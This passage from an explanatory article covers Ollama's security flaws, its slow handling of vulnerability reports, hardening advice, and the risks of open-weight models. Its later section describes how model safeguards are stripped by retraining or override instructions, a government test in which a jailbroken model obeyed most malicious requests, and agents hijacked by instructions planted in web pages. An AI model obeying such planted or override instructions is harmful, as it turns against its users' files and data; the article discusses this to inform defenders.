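Ollama fixed Bleeding Llama 22 days after Cyera reported it on 2 February. But the release notes didn't mention a security problem, and the flaw had no CVE number until 28 April. Security software uses these public identifiers to recognise known flaws, so for two months most owners had no reason to hurry to install the fix.

Striga had a worse experience reporting the Windows flaws. It wrote to Ollama's security address on 27 January and never got a reply from that address, according to Help Net Security. One maintainer acknowledged the report by personal email, then stopped answering. After five weeks Poland's national response team, CERT Polska (2026), took over, and it published a warning on 29 April. Ollama's developers added a fix to the code 12 days later. The release notes described it only as a change to "harden update flows".

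Others also struggled to get an answer from Ollama. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a notice from an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, says it couldn't reach Ollama about a memory leak and that no fix was available in April. The leak is so similar to Bleeding Llama that version 0.17.1 may have fixed both. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) says the programme told Ollama in May 2025 about a flaw that could crash the server. The programme published the flaw as unfixed on 8 July 2026, the day before Ollama announced its funding.

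These cases suggest that Ollama's engineers can fix problems quickly but the company is bad at receiving reports and warning users. Its small staff explains some of the delay, but answering security reports doesn't take many people, and Ollama advertises its use by large companies.

The researchers' advice, updated for the repairs, comes down to a few steps:

- Install the current version. Anyone on Windows with a version before 0.23.3 should download it from Ollama's website instead of using the old updater.
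- Keep the default network setting. If other people need access, put a login system and a firewall in front of the server. Moving it to another port does little, since Censys found more than a quarter of open instances on unusual ports.
- Replace any passwords and API keys stored on a server that ran a version before 0.17.1 and was open to an untrusted network.
- Import model files only from publishers you trust.
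- Turn off cloud models before working with data that must stay on the machine.

In May, researchers also told Windows users to turn off automatic update downloads. That made sense while the updater was unsafe, but on a current version, turning them off would only delay the next fix.

### What nobody can supervise

These steps protect a computer's owner from other people, but they don't stop the owner from using a model to harm someone. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. A downloaded model stays on the user's machine, which protects the user from losing access but also means that nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

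An open model's safeguards are also easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests to write malware, but anyone with the parameters can undo this with further training. Sometimes a written instruction to ignore the safeguards is enough. SentinelLABS found standard instructions like this on at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could see only the instructions that servers exposed. Some people remove safeguards for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction.

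Official tests have found weak safeguards even in unmodified open models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers planted to divert them from their task.

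The second result matters to people who run agents at home, because a web page or document can contain hidden instructions and the agent may have access to private files. DeepSeek has since released several newer models, so the exact figures are out of date. The figures also compare particular developers' models, so they don't show that every open model is easier to misuse than every closed one.

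How much harm open models add depends on the task. Even a small, old model can write a convincing phishing email, so restricting new releases would do little to stop phishing. The concern is greater for abilities that only the best models have, such as finding unknown flaws in important software. Open models lag closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds for dangerous abilities too, monitoring closed models gives defenders only about four months to prepare before people can use similar abilities unmonitored.

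Supporters of open models reply that openness also helps defenders. Because DeepSeek had published its parameters, government testers could examine the model without the company's help. Police often can't send confidential case files to an outside service, and Murtuza describes local models as a way for investigators to get help with them. A company can similarly use a local model to check private code for flaws. SentinelLABS warns about open servers but accepts that open models allow research and uses that hosted services can't match.

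These are real benefits, and they largely settle the matter for models already in circulation, since restrictions can't bring back the copies. The argument is weaker for more capable models that developers haven't released yet. If outsiders discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer can change the next version but not the copies people already have. Testing before release is therefore much more important for an open model than for a closed one.

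SentinelLABS calls the result a "governance inversion", in which thousands of owners decide how to run and protect models that come from a few developers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common model families on the servers it found, whichever way it counted them.

Ollama has little control over this wider problem. The same models run on llama.cpp and LM Studio, and removing one from Ollama's library wouldn't delete the copies elsewhere. It has much more control over the open servers. It could require a password whenever an owner lets other computers connect, which would protect people who don't realise what the setting does. Ollama is popular because it is easy for beginners, who are the users most likely to leave a server open by mistake. llama.cpp's server already lets owners require a key.
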